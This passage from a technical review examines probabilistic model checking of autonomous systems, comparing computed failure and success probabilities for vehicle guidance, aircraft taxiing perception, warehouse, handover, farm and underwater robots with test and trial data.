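Ghadhab and colleagues gave no reason for the 10,000-hour vehicle lifetime, and some of their graphs extend to 50,000 hours. They cited ISO 26262 for the other main time horizon, a one-hour drive.

The paper classifies the system as ASIL D and gives that level's limit as 10⁻⁸ hardware failures per hour. Dividing its lifetime failure probabilities by 10,000 hours gives averages of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which are 100 to 600 times the limit. The paper draws no conclusion from this. No arrangement of computers could have met the limit at the assumed rates, because the car needs all four of its actuators and these alone contribute 4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. As with the search drone's controllers, the assumed rates can be used to compare designs but not to judge whether any of them is safe enough. Storm's web page *DFTs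 for vehicle guidance systems* offers all eight fault trees for download, so a manufacturer could insert its own rates.

The 2019 averages are the better ones to use when comparing sources. *Model-Based Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gave 2.49 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for the design with three copies. But dividing the 2017 paper's lifetime probability of 0.0158 by 10,000 hours gives 1.58 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which matches the later paper.

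A system's failure rate can change over time even when its components fail at constant rates. The design with three copies has a computed mean time to failure of 86,000 hours. It would be about 625,000 hours if the design kept failing at its average rate over the first 10,000 hours, but the risk rises as the redundant components fail. The choice of time horizon therefore affects comparisons between designs. Over 10,000 hours, the design with three copies is 1.6 times as likely to fail as the best design, but its mean time to failure is a quarter as long.

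Another measure limits how long the car may drive with reduced function. For the full and safety paths on three computers, the probability that the car loses some function during its lifetime and then fails completely within the next hour is 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. The probability that it fails without a reduced-function stage is about 0.010. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from these failures without warning, so a limit shorter than one hour would make almost no difference.

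The paper describes one of its measures as the risk of failure within a one-hour drive when function is already reduced, but the values are between 0.21 and 0.74. No component in the model fails fast enough to produce these values in an hour, whether they are probabilities of failure or of survival. They must refer to the 10,000-hour lifetime, which also fits the formula.

### An emergency mode with its own horizon

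Kölbl and Leue (2018), in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, compared two layouts of a similar system over a one-hour drive, again with assumed rates. In one, the program that chooses between the normal and the emergency route has its own highly reliable control unit, and the probability of losing control of the car is 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. In the other, the program shares the backup computer, and the probability is 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ because a single undetected fault in that computer is enough to cause this. Kölbl and Leue assigned ASIL D to this hazard but did not test either figure against a limit, and both exceed 10⁻⁸.

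They also assumed that the emergency mode has to work for 10 seconds so that the car can reach a safe place. The probability that the car enters this mode during the drive and then fails within 10 seconds is 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the safer layout and 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ for the other. The less safe layout has the lower probability because it more often fails without entering the emergency mode. A limit on emergency-mode failures alone would therefore favour the less safe layout.

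### A drone flight in phases

A single failure rate for a whole journey cannot represent differences between its parts. Steurer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Dependability Assessment of Phased-Mission Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, divided a delivery flight into take-off, flight to the landing area, a search for a landing spot, and landing. Each phase has its own duration and its own load factor, which multiplies the components' failure rates. The base rates come from reliability handbooks and expert knowledge.

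Engineers can attach separate requirements to each phase, but the example checks only that the probability of the GPS failing before the search begins is below 0.001. The computed probability is 0.00041, so the requirement holds. The horizon is the start of the search phase instead of a fixed time. Take-off lasts 60 time units with a load factor of 1.5, and the flight to the landing area lasts 100 on average with a factor of 0.5. Take-off is shorter but accounts for nearly two-thirds of the GPS's load-weighted exposure before the search.

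The paper gives no reason for the 0.001. Losing GPS is also not the same as crashing, because if the GPS fails on the way to the landing area, the drone skips the search and lands immediately. The result does not include an estimate of how dangerous that landing would be.

### Wear, shared causes and misread scenes

A component with a constant failure rate is as likely to fail in its next hour when it is old as when it is new. Real components often fail more at the start and end of their lives, so their failure rate follows a bathtub curve. On TRW's advice, Aljazzar and colleagues justified a constant rate on the grounds that factory tests catch the early failures and cars are out of use before the late ones begin. This is plausible for electronics, but less so for actuators with moving parts over 10,000 hours or more. A modeller can represent wear by making a component pass through several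 stages before it fails. Ghadhab and colleagues pointed to simulation methods that allow other failure patterns.

Fault trees treat failures as independent unless the modeller links them. Ghadhab and colleagues linked each program to the computer and data connections it uses, but they assumed that the programs had no design faults. This assumption especially favours the design with three copies, because a fault in the shared software could make all three give the same wrong answer, which the voter would accept. If this happened once in a million hours, it would raise the design's lifetime failure probability from 0.016 to about 0.026.

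Kölbl and Leue also included software failures, assuming a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for perception. They noted that ISO 26262 relies on testing and other checks to remove design faults and does not cover random software failures. Their model still treats such a failure as a breakdown from which the program can recover, not as a plausible but wrong reading of the road.

A car can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as designed, but none of these studies includes that event. Kölbl and Leue wrote that ISO 26262 does not cover this area, known as safety of the intended function, and that a separate standard was in preparation. They also said that their method did not deal adequately with the neural networks used in perception. An hourly failure rate would represent perception errors poorly, because they depend more on what is in front of the car than on how long its computer has been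 running. Estimating their probability requires testing the perception system in the conditions where it will operate.

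## Studies that measure perception errors or test failures first

Engineers can measure how often a perception system errs by running it on images whose correct interpretation they know. They can then build a Markov model in which the measured frequencies replace the camera and neural network, and model-check it. They can also test a whole vehicle and count its failures. Both approaches use data instead of guesses, though the data come from a limited set of tests.

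### From misread pictures to a crash probability

Boeing is developing an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera picture how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it points, and a controller steers accordingly. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) set out to compute the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line, which takes it off the taxiway, and the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees away from the line, which makes it hard to manoeuvre.

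TaxiNet has 24 layers and processes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, far too much detail for a PRISM model. The team therefore treated the camera and the network as a single component that receives the aircraft's true position and returns an estimate, which is sometimes wrong. They divided positions into five bands and headings into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known positions. They then counted how often the network gave each estimate for each true value. A table of such counts is a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

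| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 96% |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 67% |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 52% |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a transition probability. For example, when the aircraft points straight, the probability that TaxiNet estimates it as pointing left is 2,139/7,035, or 0.304. A second matrix gives the probabilities for position estimates, and the model treats heading and position errors as independent. The controller and the aircraft's movements are deterministic, so all the randomness in the Markov chain comes from the two matrices.

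A hand calculation from the published model shows how these errors add up. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight. It cannot fail in the first control cycle, but a wrong estimate can make the controller turn it needlessly, to the right with probability 0.266 and to the left with probability 0.121. After a right turn, the aircraft is right of the line and points right. A second right turn would take it past the 35-degree limit. The controller makes that turn with probability 0.037, nearly always because TaxiNet estimates that the aircraft is on the line and points left.

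The probability of a heading failure within two cycles is therefore about 0.266 × 0.037, or 0.0098. Two left turns in a row add almost nothing, since TaxiNet's estimates are rarely wrong when the aircraft points left. The probability rises to 0.017 within three cycles. The aircraft needs at least three cycles to leave the taxiway, and the probability that it does so within three is 0.009.

TaxiNet misjudges the heading in 30% of the pictures, but the aircraft fails in only a few per cent of these short runs because the controller usually corrects a needless turn in the next cycle. The safety of a vehicle depends on which perception errors occur, where they occur, and whether the controller can recover, so the accuracy of its perception system is a poor guide to its safety.

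Păsăreanu and colleagues used the quantitative queries P=? [F cte=−1] and P=? [F he=−1], where −1 marks a failure in position or heading, respectively. The formulas have no time horizon and no probability bound. The model has no state for an aircraft that has arrived, so it needs a counter to stop the aircraft after a set number of cycles. The team plotted the failure probabilities against that number.

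The researchers also added a guard that rejects pictures on which TaxiNet is likely to be badly wrong. It accepted 9,125 pictures (82%), and TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 76% on those, compared with 70% on all the pictures. When the guard rejects a picture, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. The guard lowered both failure probabilities, and the computed probability of aborting was very small.

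The idea of replacing the camera and network with a matrix came from the group's earlier method, DeepDECS, which Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues developed to synthesise controllers with safety guarantees. In related work on cars, *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) presented a method for synthesising a controller that keeps drivers attentive when they share control with an automated system. The team had not yet integrated the neural network that predicts how the driver will take over, so the analysis did not include the network's errors.

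### Counting the failures of a whole vehicle

*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) models the situations that a vehicle encounters instead of its perception errors. The vehicle patrols a warehouse with automatic doors, human workers and other robots. Four yes-or-no conditions define 16 possible situations: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, and whether a static obstacle, a person or another robot is present. Each situation that occurs in testing becomes a state of a Markov chain. The probabilities of moving between situations and of failing come from test data.

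In the emptiest situation, the vehicle fails with probability 0.01 per transition. It stays in the same situation with probability 0.85, and otherwise it meets a robot or a person or goes through a door. The query is

P=? [F<10 "fail"]

which covers nine transitions. From the emptiest situation the result is 0.201. It would be only 1 − 0.99⁹, or 0.086, if the vehicle stayed there throughout, but the vehicle can move into more dangerous situations. With another robot nearby, for example, the failure probability is 0.076 per transition.

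Across the starting situations, the probability of failure within nine transitions ranges from 0.112 to 0.439. The vehicle therefore survives any nine transitions with probability at most 0.888, 90 transitions with probability at most 0.888¹⁰, or about 0.30, and 900 transitions with probability at most 0.000007. Failure is the only absorbing state, and the vehicle can reach it from every situation, so without the horizon the query would return 1 for every starting situation and could not rank them by risk.

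Proma and colleagues do not say how long a transition lasts, so readers cannot convert the horizon into time or 0.201 into a risk per hour or per shift. They also do not report how many tests they ran. They suggest comparing the results with a threshold but do not set one.

Surprisingly, the most dangerous starting situation has only another robot nearby, while the safest has an obstacle, a person and a robot. The vehicle might slow down in a crowd, or the crowded situation might have come up too rarely in testing for a reliable estimate, but the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

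The model has 12 situations instead of 16 because the case study assumes that the vehicle never met an obstacle in a doorway during testing. Leaving out those four situations amounts to giving them probability zero. Proma and colleagues recognise that testing can miss rare but safety-critical situations.

### Intervals instead of single frequencies

The taxiing model has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In 2,101 pictures of left-pointing aircraft, TaxiNet never estimated that the aircraft pointed right, so the model treats this error as impossible. But the true rate could be as high as about 0.0014 at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the counts in the matrices to compute confidence intervals for the final failure probabilities, but they left out errors that never occurred in the data. The calculation was also slow and could handle only three control cycles within a two-hour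 limit.

An interval Markov model is a faster alternative. It gives each transition probability a range. In PRISM's drone exercise, the modeller chose the ranges for the wind, but here they depend on the amount of data. If a detector finds an obstacle in 180 of 200 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection probability is roughly 0.85 to 0.94. With 1,800 of 2,000, it narrows to about 0.89 to 0.91.

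Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that these intervals miss a second source of error. A model checker needs a finite number of states, so the modeller divides the distance to an obstacle into bins, perhaps 5 metres wide. The measured detection frequency is an average over the bin, and detection may be noticeably worse at the far end than at the near end. To account for this, they fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance and widen each bin's interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin.

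Narrower bins contain fewer pictures each, which widens the confidence intervals, but wider bins need more of the extra widening. The confidence level for each interval also has to rise with the number of bins, because one wrong interval could invalidate the result. To be 95% sure that all 50 intervals are right, the modeller needs 99.9% confidence in each.

The method was tested in the CARLA driving simulator on a car that brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle. The safety property requires the car to stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle. The formula sets no limit on the number of steps, but every run ends within a limited number because the car always either stops or collides.

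To measure detection, they simulated 500 approaches at 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 data points. They then ran 500 separate braking tests from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second to see how often the car crashed. It crashed in 330 of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the collision probability.

The model that used plain frequencies gave a range of probabilities because its simplified dynamics do not fully determine the car's movements, but this range did not contain the true probability at any bin width. With confidence intervals alone, the range contained the true probability only for narrow bins. With the extra widening, it did so at every bin width, although the ranges became quite wide for large bins in a companion experiment with an artificial detector.

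This is strong evidence against relying on plain frequencies, at least for this car. The full method's guarantee, however, assumes that the fitted curve does not understate how much detection varies within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues found that this largely held in their experiments and left the theory for later. The confidence intervals also assume independent pictures, but the 181,000 data points came from 500 approaches, about 360 from each, and successive pictures from one approach look nearly alike. They therefore contain less information than the same number of independent pictures would.

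### Errors that persist

The similarity between successive pictures also causes a larger problem when the model runs. All these perception models draw a new error at every step, regardless of what happened at the step before, but low sun or a dirty lens can spoil many pictures in a row.

Suppose a car takes three pictures of an obstacle while there is still time to brake, and its detector misses the obstacle in 10% of pictures. If the errors are independent, the detector misses the obstacle in all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. If the cause of a miss always lasts for all three pictures, the probability is 0.1, a hundred times higher.

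An interval model helps only a little with persistent errors, because it covers them only if the miss rate immediately after a miss is still within the interval. With the interval from 200 pictures, the miss rate could be as high as 0.15, which would give three independent misses a probability of 0.0034. Assuming independence may also make the taxiing system's guard seem more effective than it is. The model gives three rejected pictures in a row a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.006, but if glare caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next two.

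Persistent errors do not always increase risk. If a single misread image were enough to cause a crash, errors concentrated in a few drives would cause fewer crashes than the same number spread over many drives. Assuming that errors are independent therefore does not, in general, give either an upper or a lower bound on the risk.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues returned to TaxiNet and addressed lighting, a persistent cause of perception errors, by separating the bright images from the dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. They built a confusion matrix for each condition and defined a scenario as 20 time steps under one condition. As in the earlier study, the query P=? [F error] has no horizon, and a timer in the model ends the scenario.

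The table gives the probability of failure over two consecutive scenarios. The aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9, and the probabilities are for the worst starting position within that constraint. In the pooled case, the lighting varies randomly from step to step, in the same proportions as in the original data.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
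|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure might be tolerable as an average over many trips, but it is ten times the true figure for a trip in steady bright light and only slightly more than half the true figure for a trip in the dark. An operator who saw only the pooled figure would not know that keeping the aircraft off dark taxiways would remove most of the risk.

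An operator may not know the order of bright and dark scenarios in advance, so the study also derives a limit on the probability of failure that holds for any order. If the probability of failure in one scenario is at most ε, and an aircraft that survives a scenario is always left in a state where the same limit applies, then the probability of failure over k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright scenarios with ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.096 over ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, the smallest ε for which the method worked in the study was 0.306, so the limit is 0.52 over two scenarios and 0.84 over five. The true probability may be lower, because the formula assumes the worst permitted case in every scenario.

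The method can also start from a largest acceptable probability, such as 0.05 or 0.01, and calculate which starting positions satisfy that bound. Watson and colleagues chose these values as illustrations and warned that their models are highly simplified and that readers should not take the computed probabilities too literally.

In a second case study, a simulated race car uses laser distance measurements to drive along track segments, with 30 steps for each. The worst-case probability of failure is 0.338 over four left turns and 0.069 over four right turns. Failure includes taking too long to finish a segment as well as crashing, so these are not crash probabilities alone. For straight segments, the computed probability of failure is zero from a suitable start, however many segments follow, but the model again assigns probability zero to any misreading that did not occur in the data.

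Splitting the data into scenarios accounts only for causes of error that the modeller has identified and has data for. Within the dark scenario, the modeller still treats the errors in different pictures as independent, so a dirty lens would have the same effect as before.

### When the new environment differs from the test data

Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed that the test pictures represent the pictures the aircraft will encounter in use, and that this does not change over time. Confidence intervals also depend on this assumption. They account for the limited number of test pictures, but not for differences between the test environment and the one where the aircraft operates. An interval computed from a million daytime pictures would be very narrow but might be useless at night.

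Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, added a test of whether an interval model still fits a new environment. In their first example, an agent moves across a square of side 12 towards a target whose position it can only estimate. They divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates from each. The property is that the agent reaches the target area within 100 steps without hitting a barricade, and its formula includes the 100-step limit.

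The model checker found a success probability of at least 0.69 from the corner furthest from the target. This bound holds if the intervals contain the true error rates, which they do with 95% confidence. In simulation, the agent succeeded every time in four sets of 1,000 runs. The bound is lower than the simulated success rate because of the worst-case assumptions, and much of the gap depends on the size of the tiles. In a separate experiment, the guaranteed success probability was 0.036 with tiles of side 1.0 and 0.9998 with tiles of side 0.5. The 0.69 bound also used tiles of side 0.5, so the two experiments probably started from different positions.

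The second example is a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, guided by a network that estimates its position from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991 for a car that starts close to the top at maximum speed. That car needs only a few steps, so the 200-step horizon hardly matters and the result gives little information about the difficult part of the task.

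To test a new environment, the team collects estimates there and compares them with the old model. For each tile, they calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals, then take the median over all tiles. In the first example, the median was between 0.65 and 0.78 when the environment had not changed and zero in all ten changed environments.

The changes were large, however. Even in the mildest changed environment, the agent's success rate fell from 100% to about 50%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes, which an operator is most likely to miss, because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the model. The median is also insensitive to local problems, since it can stay well above zero when the error rates change in fewer than half the tiles, even if those tiles are next to the barricades. The formal guarantee is for the stricter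 method, which uses the lowest value instead of the median, but a few tiles with little data can make that value too low to be useful.

Their test takes place before deployment and requires new data with known true positions. In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, Fan and Lin (2025) proposed repeating the process while the robot is in use. Their system periodically monitors the perception network, repairs it when necessary, measures its errors again and synthesises a new controller from the updated Markov chain. A second component keeps the robot running during the repair. Fan and Lin report substantial improvements over baseline methods in a collision-avoidance case study. Between checks, though, the robot still relies on error rates that may be out of date.

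## Predictions compared with real robots

Engineers can check a computed probability by running the real robot many times and counting how often the event occurs. Few model-checking studies do this, partly because physical trials are slow and expensive. The clearest example is a robot that hands objects to people, for which the first predicted success rate was badly wrong.

### A robot that hands over an object

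In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) combined model checking, simulation and physical trials to study BERT 2, an upper-body humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. BERT 2 picks up an object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. It lets go only if its sensors detect that the person is looking at the object, holding it and pulling gently.

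The study's main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a hypothetical factory, or at least 60% in a research laboratory. The factory version, in PRISM's notation, is

P≥0.95 [F handoverSuccessful]

The formula has no time horizon, but in the model the robot gives up after 100 seconds. The bound applies to success, and a failed handover need not hurt anyone, because the robot usually keeps hold of the object. But failures happen often enough to be counted, so the study is a good test of the method.

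The first PRISM model assumed a cooperative person who did everything right. The team had no sensor data yet, so it also assumed that each sensor reading was correct with probability 0.95. PRISM computed a success probability of 0.999995, well above both requirements. All three sensors are right at once only 86% of the time, but the model repeated the readings every fraction of a second, so a handover failed only if the sensors kept disagreeing for over a minute. The gap of 0.000005 between the result and 1 is about the size of the error that PRISM's default stopping rule would leave here, so the exact probability may be even closer to 1.

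The team then ran the robot's own control code in a physics simulator. The simulated robot sometimes dropped the object, which the PRISM model did not allow for, and only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The team then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, so the failure was real but much less common than in the simulation.

Finally, ten volunteers each practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, then took part in ten handovers. Of the 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. In seven of the failures the robot did not register a gentle pull, in three the tracking system got the object's position wrong, and in two the robot dropped the object. The simulation's 80% was closer to this result than PRISM's figure, but partly by luck, since the simulation had too many drops and none of the missed sensor readings.

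### Fitting the models to the trials

The team then gave the simulated robot and object more realistic physical properties, made the simulated tracking system lose the object in 3.1% of readings, and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error until the failure rate was about right. In 500 new simulations, 87.8% of handovers succeeded.

The PRISM model took longer to fix:

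| Source of the figure | Handover success |
|---|---|
| First PRISM model, with assumed sensor accuracy | 0.999995 |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Retuned simulation | 439 of 500 |
| PRISM with measured sensor error rates | 0.999995 |
| PRISM with one reading per sensor | 0.900 |
| PRISM with dropped objects added | 0.882 |
| PRISM with a software crash added | 0.880 |

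Replacing the assumed sensor accuracy with measured values barely changed the prediction, because the model still allowed repeated readings. The measured rates were per handover, so they already accounted for any repeated readings. One sensor missed the pull in 7 of 98 handovers even though it could take more readings during each one, perhaps because a person who pulls too gently tends to keep doing so. The same problem of persistent errors affects the perception models. The prediction became realistic only when the team limited each sensor to one reading per handover.

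The crash in the last row came from the retuned simulation, where the control code stopped with an error in one run out of 500. It never happened in the trials with volunteers.

Webster and colleagues concluded that all three methods agreed on a success rate of about 88%, within 0.1 percentage points. However, the final PRISM figure can be reproduced by multiplying four success rates from the trials and the simulation. These were 0.98 for the grip, 91/98 for the pressure sensor, 95/98 for the location sensor and 0.998 for the software, and their product is 0.880. Three of the four rates came from the same 100 handovers that the model was supposed to match. The agreement therefore shows that the model combines the failures correctly and that the list of failures accounts for the trials, but not that the model can predict new results. The study does not report a test in which the team predicted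 the result of further handovers, perhaps with different people or objects, and then carried them out.

The 0.1-point agreement also looks more precise than the data allow. If the 100 handovers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the real success rate would be roughly 80% to 93%, which is enough to conclude that the robot meets the laboratory requirement and fails the factory one. But the handovers were probably not independent, because one volunteer accounted for four of the twelve failures. The gaze sensor never failed in 98 handovers, so the revised model gives it an error rate of zero, but the data are also consistent with a rate of up to 3%. At 3%, the predicted success rate would drop to about 85%.

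The fitted model is still useful for exploring changes to the robot. If the pressure sensor never missed a pull and everything else stayed the same, the success rate would be 0.948. This is just short of the factory requirement, so the designers would have to fix at least one other fault to meet it. This rate can't be read directly from the trials, but it can be calculated with the same multiplication.

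### The safety requirements of the same robot

BERT 2 also had requirements more directly related to safety. It had to start at a restricted speed, keep its hand below 250 millimetres per second when within 10 centimetres of a person, and not close its hand when a person was too near. PRISM could not check any of these because the model did not include distances or speeds. In the trials, the robot broke the starting-speed rule in 20 of the 98 runs where the team could check it. (The paper's text gives 78 violations, but its table lists 78 passes and 20 violations.) The retuned simulation broke the rule in 63 of 500 runs. Webster and colleagues recommended limiting the robot's speed when it resets.

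Another requirement was that the robot should not hand over the object unless the person is ready. PRISM gave a probability of 1 that the robot meets this requirement, which follows from the model's assumptions that the person is always ready and the sensors never report readiness wrongly. The trials with volunteers didn't test the requirement because the volunteers were always ready too. The robot passed all 53 relevant cases in simulation, but the automatic check used the sensor readings to decide whether the person was ready. None of the three methods tested what happens when the sensors wrongly report that someone has taken hold of a heavy part.

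### A farm robot with harmful light

Commercial robots treat strawberry plants at night with ultraviolet light, which controls mildew but can damage people's eyes. An earlier hazard analysis had identified the riskiest moment as the robot's move from one row to the next, when a worker might approach from the side. In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) modelled this situation as a Markov chain covering the person, the robot and the system that detects people. They counted a person as injured if the person came within 3 metres of the robot, an area they called the red zone.

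The team drew the three parts as diagrams in RoboChart, a design language for robot software, and a tool translated them into PRISM. The main query was

P=? [F (human in red zone ∧ robot changing rows ∧ ticks = t)]

The query sets no bound, and the value t comes from a clock inside the model that stops after 20 ticks.

Ye and Woodcock (2024) explain in *RoboCertProb* that the time limit is in the model's clock instead of the formula because the translation from RoboChart adds many intermediate steps. F≤10 would count ten steps of the generated model, which may cover less than one tick of the robot's clock. Ye and Woodcock still consider such formulas useful for rough checks.

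The query covers a single value of the clock, so it gives the probability that the person is in danger at tick t, not the probability that the person has been in danger by then. Ye and Woodcock computed this for each t from 1 to 19 in 12 scenarios, for a total of 228 results. In each scenario, the largest result is a lower bound on the probability that the person is ever in danger during those ticks, and the sum of all 19 is an upper bound. Replacing ticks = t with ticks ≤ t in the query would give the probability that the person has been in danger by tick t.

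The scenarios differ in how cautious the person is and how good the detector is. For example, a person who does not know the risk moves closer with probability 0.7 at each of the first two stages and enters the red zone with probability 0.5. A normal detector detects a person more than 7 metres away with probability 0.4 and a person between 3 and 7 metres away with probability 0.7. A high-performance detector does so with probability 0.99 at both distances. The team assumed these values for an early design study.

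A rough calculation shows how much the comparison between detectors depends on whether their misses are independent. Suppose the person walks straight towards the robot and the detector gets one chance in each of the two outer zones. If the misses are independent, the normal detector misses the person both times with probability 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, and the high-performance one with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is 1,800 times lower. But if a row of plants hides the person in both zones, a miss in one makes a miss in the other more likely. At worst, the probabilities of missing both times would be 0.3 and 0.01, a difference of only 30 times.

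Adam and colleagues intended their results for comparing design concepts, such as a better detector against a better warning system, not for predicting injuries. They gave no count of real encounters to compare with the model. Such a count would be feasible because the robots already work on farms and could record each time someone comes within 7 metres and whether the detector detected them. Those records would replace the assumed approach and detection probabilities long before enough injuries had occurred to count.

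### Factory robots

Ye and Woodcock used the same tools on the high-voltage controller of an industrial painting robot. They checked five requirements, including that the actual voltage always follows the requested one. None involves a probability, and the robot's design satisfied all five. An earlier check of the same design with FDR, a non-probabilistic model checker, had produced the same results. The agreement is good evidence that the translation into PRISM works, but both checks used the same diagrams, so an error in them would affect both.

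The automatic translation also produced very large models. Checking one requirement needed about eight billion states in PRISM, compared with about 16,000 in FDR, which compresses its models.

Industrial robots that work beside people commonly have a safety controller, which slows or stops the robot when someone gets too close. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020), Gleirscher and Calinescu proposed deriving such controllers from a model. Any probability of harm computed for such a controller depends on how often people approach the robot and how often its sensors miss them. A factory could measure both within weeks, along with how often the controller stops the robot needlessly. Measuring the injury rate would take much longer, because injuries should be rare if the controller works.

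### Service robots that predict their own delays

In the STRANDS project, mobile robots worked for long periods in everyday environments such as offices and care homes. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the robots' control software also ran model checking after the design stage, repeating it as the map of the building changed.

*Probabilistic Model Checking for Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Parker, 2019) outlines a method that starts from a robot's logs of earlier journeys. The logs record how long each route took, including delays caused by people in the way, and the software uses them to estimate the probabilities in an MDP of the building. An operator writes a task as a logical formula, such as visiting zone 1 and then zone 4 without first passing through zone 3. A planning module based on PRISM finds a policy for the task and computes the probability of completing it within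 a deadline. The robot's scheduler can use this probability to decide which tasks to take on.

Bruno Lacerda, Parker and Nick Hawes developed these time-bounded guarantees in papers from 2017 and 2019. Some of the properties combine several demands, so a policy might minimise a task's expected duration while keeping the probability of success above a set value and ensuring that the robot can always reach a particular place within a time T with probability at least q. The last condition could serve a safety purpose if the place were a charging station or an emergency exit, although it is still a lower bound on the probability of success.

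Parker reports hundreds of hours of autonomous operation. This is good evidence that robots can plan with a model checker in ordinary buildings, but he does not compare the computed probabilities with the share of tasks the robots finished on time.

This kind of comparison would be fairly easy for a service robot. The team could collect all the tasks with a predicted probability near 0.95 and count how many the robot completed by the deadline. If the true rate were only 0.90, about 150 tasks would usually be enough to show it. The robot's policy may change between tasks as the map changes, but every prediction still has an outcome. The comparison would have to include every attempted task, because leaving out abandoned ones would make the planner look better than it is.

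### Underwater vehicles

Parker also describes a project that used model checking during a mission to verify new route plans for underwater vehicles searching the ocean. The main requirement was a low probability of losing the vehicle because it used too much power. The models covered the battery, component failures, currents and tides. Losing the vehicle is a real harm, so this requirement is closer to a bounded safety property than one on a service robot's delivery times. But Parker's outline gives no figure for "low" and no data on actual losses to compare with the prediction.

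A later system by Budd and colleagues (2022) planned how an underwater vehicle should collect data from a network of sensors. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that its policies outperformed existing hand-designed ones in a real-world trial. As with the drone controllers, comparing policies does not show whether the computed probabilities were accurate, even when the comparison uses real equipment.

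### Learning failure rates during operation

Handovers and late deliveries are common enough to count, but catastrophic failures of an underwater robot should be rare, and a team is unlikely to let them happen often enough to measure their rate. To show from trials alone, with 95% confidence, that such a failure happens in fewer than one mission in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 missions without one.

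Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, combine engineers' prior beliefs with data from the robot's operation to compute an interval for each rate in a continuous-time Markov chain. Model checking turns these into intervals for results such as the probability of mission success. The robot can repeat the calculation during a mission. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a mission to inspect and repair offshore wind turbines.

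For events that happen regularly, the updated rate is a weighted average of the engineers' estimate and the observed rate. Suppose the engineers expect two faults in 100 hours and trust this estimate as much as 100 hours of data. If the robot then has one fault in 200 hours, the updated rate is (2 + 1)/(100 + 200), or 0.01 per hour. If the engineers' estimates range from one to three faults per 100 hours, the updated rate is between 0.0067 and 0.0133 per hour. This interval shrinks as the robot collects more data.

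Catastrophic failures need a different method because the robot has never had one. Engineers may be able to say that they are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 hours, but not how likely each lower or higher value is. Zhao and colleagues consider every distribution of belief that fits the statement and calculate the lowest and highest updated estimates. For this example, the lowest estimate is always zero. Their formula gives these highest estimates:

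| Hours without a catastrophic failure | Highest estimate of the rate per hour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00049 |
| 1,000 | 0.00014 |
| 10,000 | 0.000104 |

The estimate never falls below 0.0001, however long the robot runs safely, because the engineers' statement allows the rate to be exactly 0.0001 and the method has to cover that case. To get a lower estimate, the engineers have to justify a stronger claim at the start. If they could also justify 50% confidence that the rate is at most 0.00001, the highest estimate after 10,000 hours would be about 0.000036.

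Zhao and colleagues' theorem is about the average rate under each possible belief, so the interval is a range of averages, although they describe it as robust because the true rate lies within it. The engineers in the example are only 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.0001, so it might be 0.001. A robot with that failure rate has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 hours without a catastrophic failure. If it does, the interval would be 0 to 0.00014, which does not contain the true rate. Anyone who needs an upper limit at a stated confidence has to calculate it separately.

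This method learns its rates from observed events, so a good fit between those rates and the robot's history does not test the predictions. The same is true of the revised handover model. A test would compare predicted mission success with the results of later missions. Zhao and colleagues point out that missions in extreme environments are often one-off or take place in unfamiliar settings, but an operator could still test predictions of recurring quantities, such as the time and energy that each inspection takes.

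## Driving controllers, learned policies and runtime monitors

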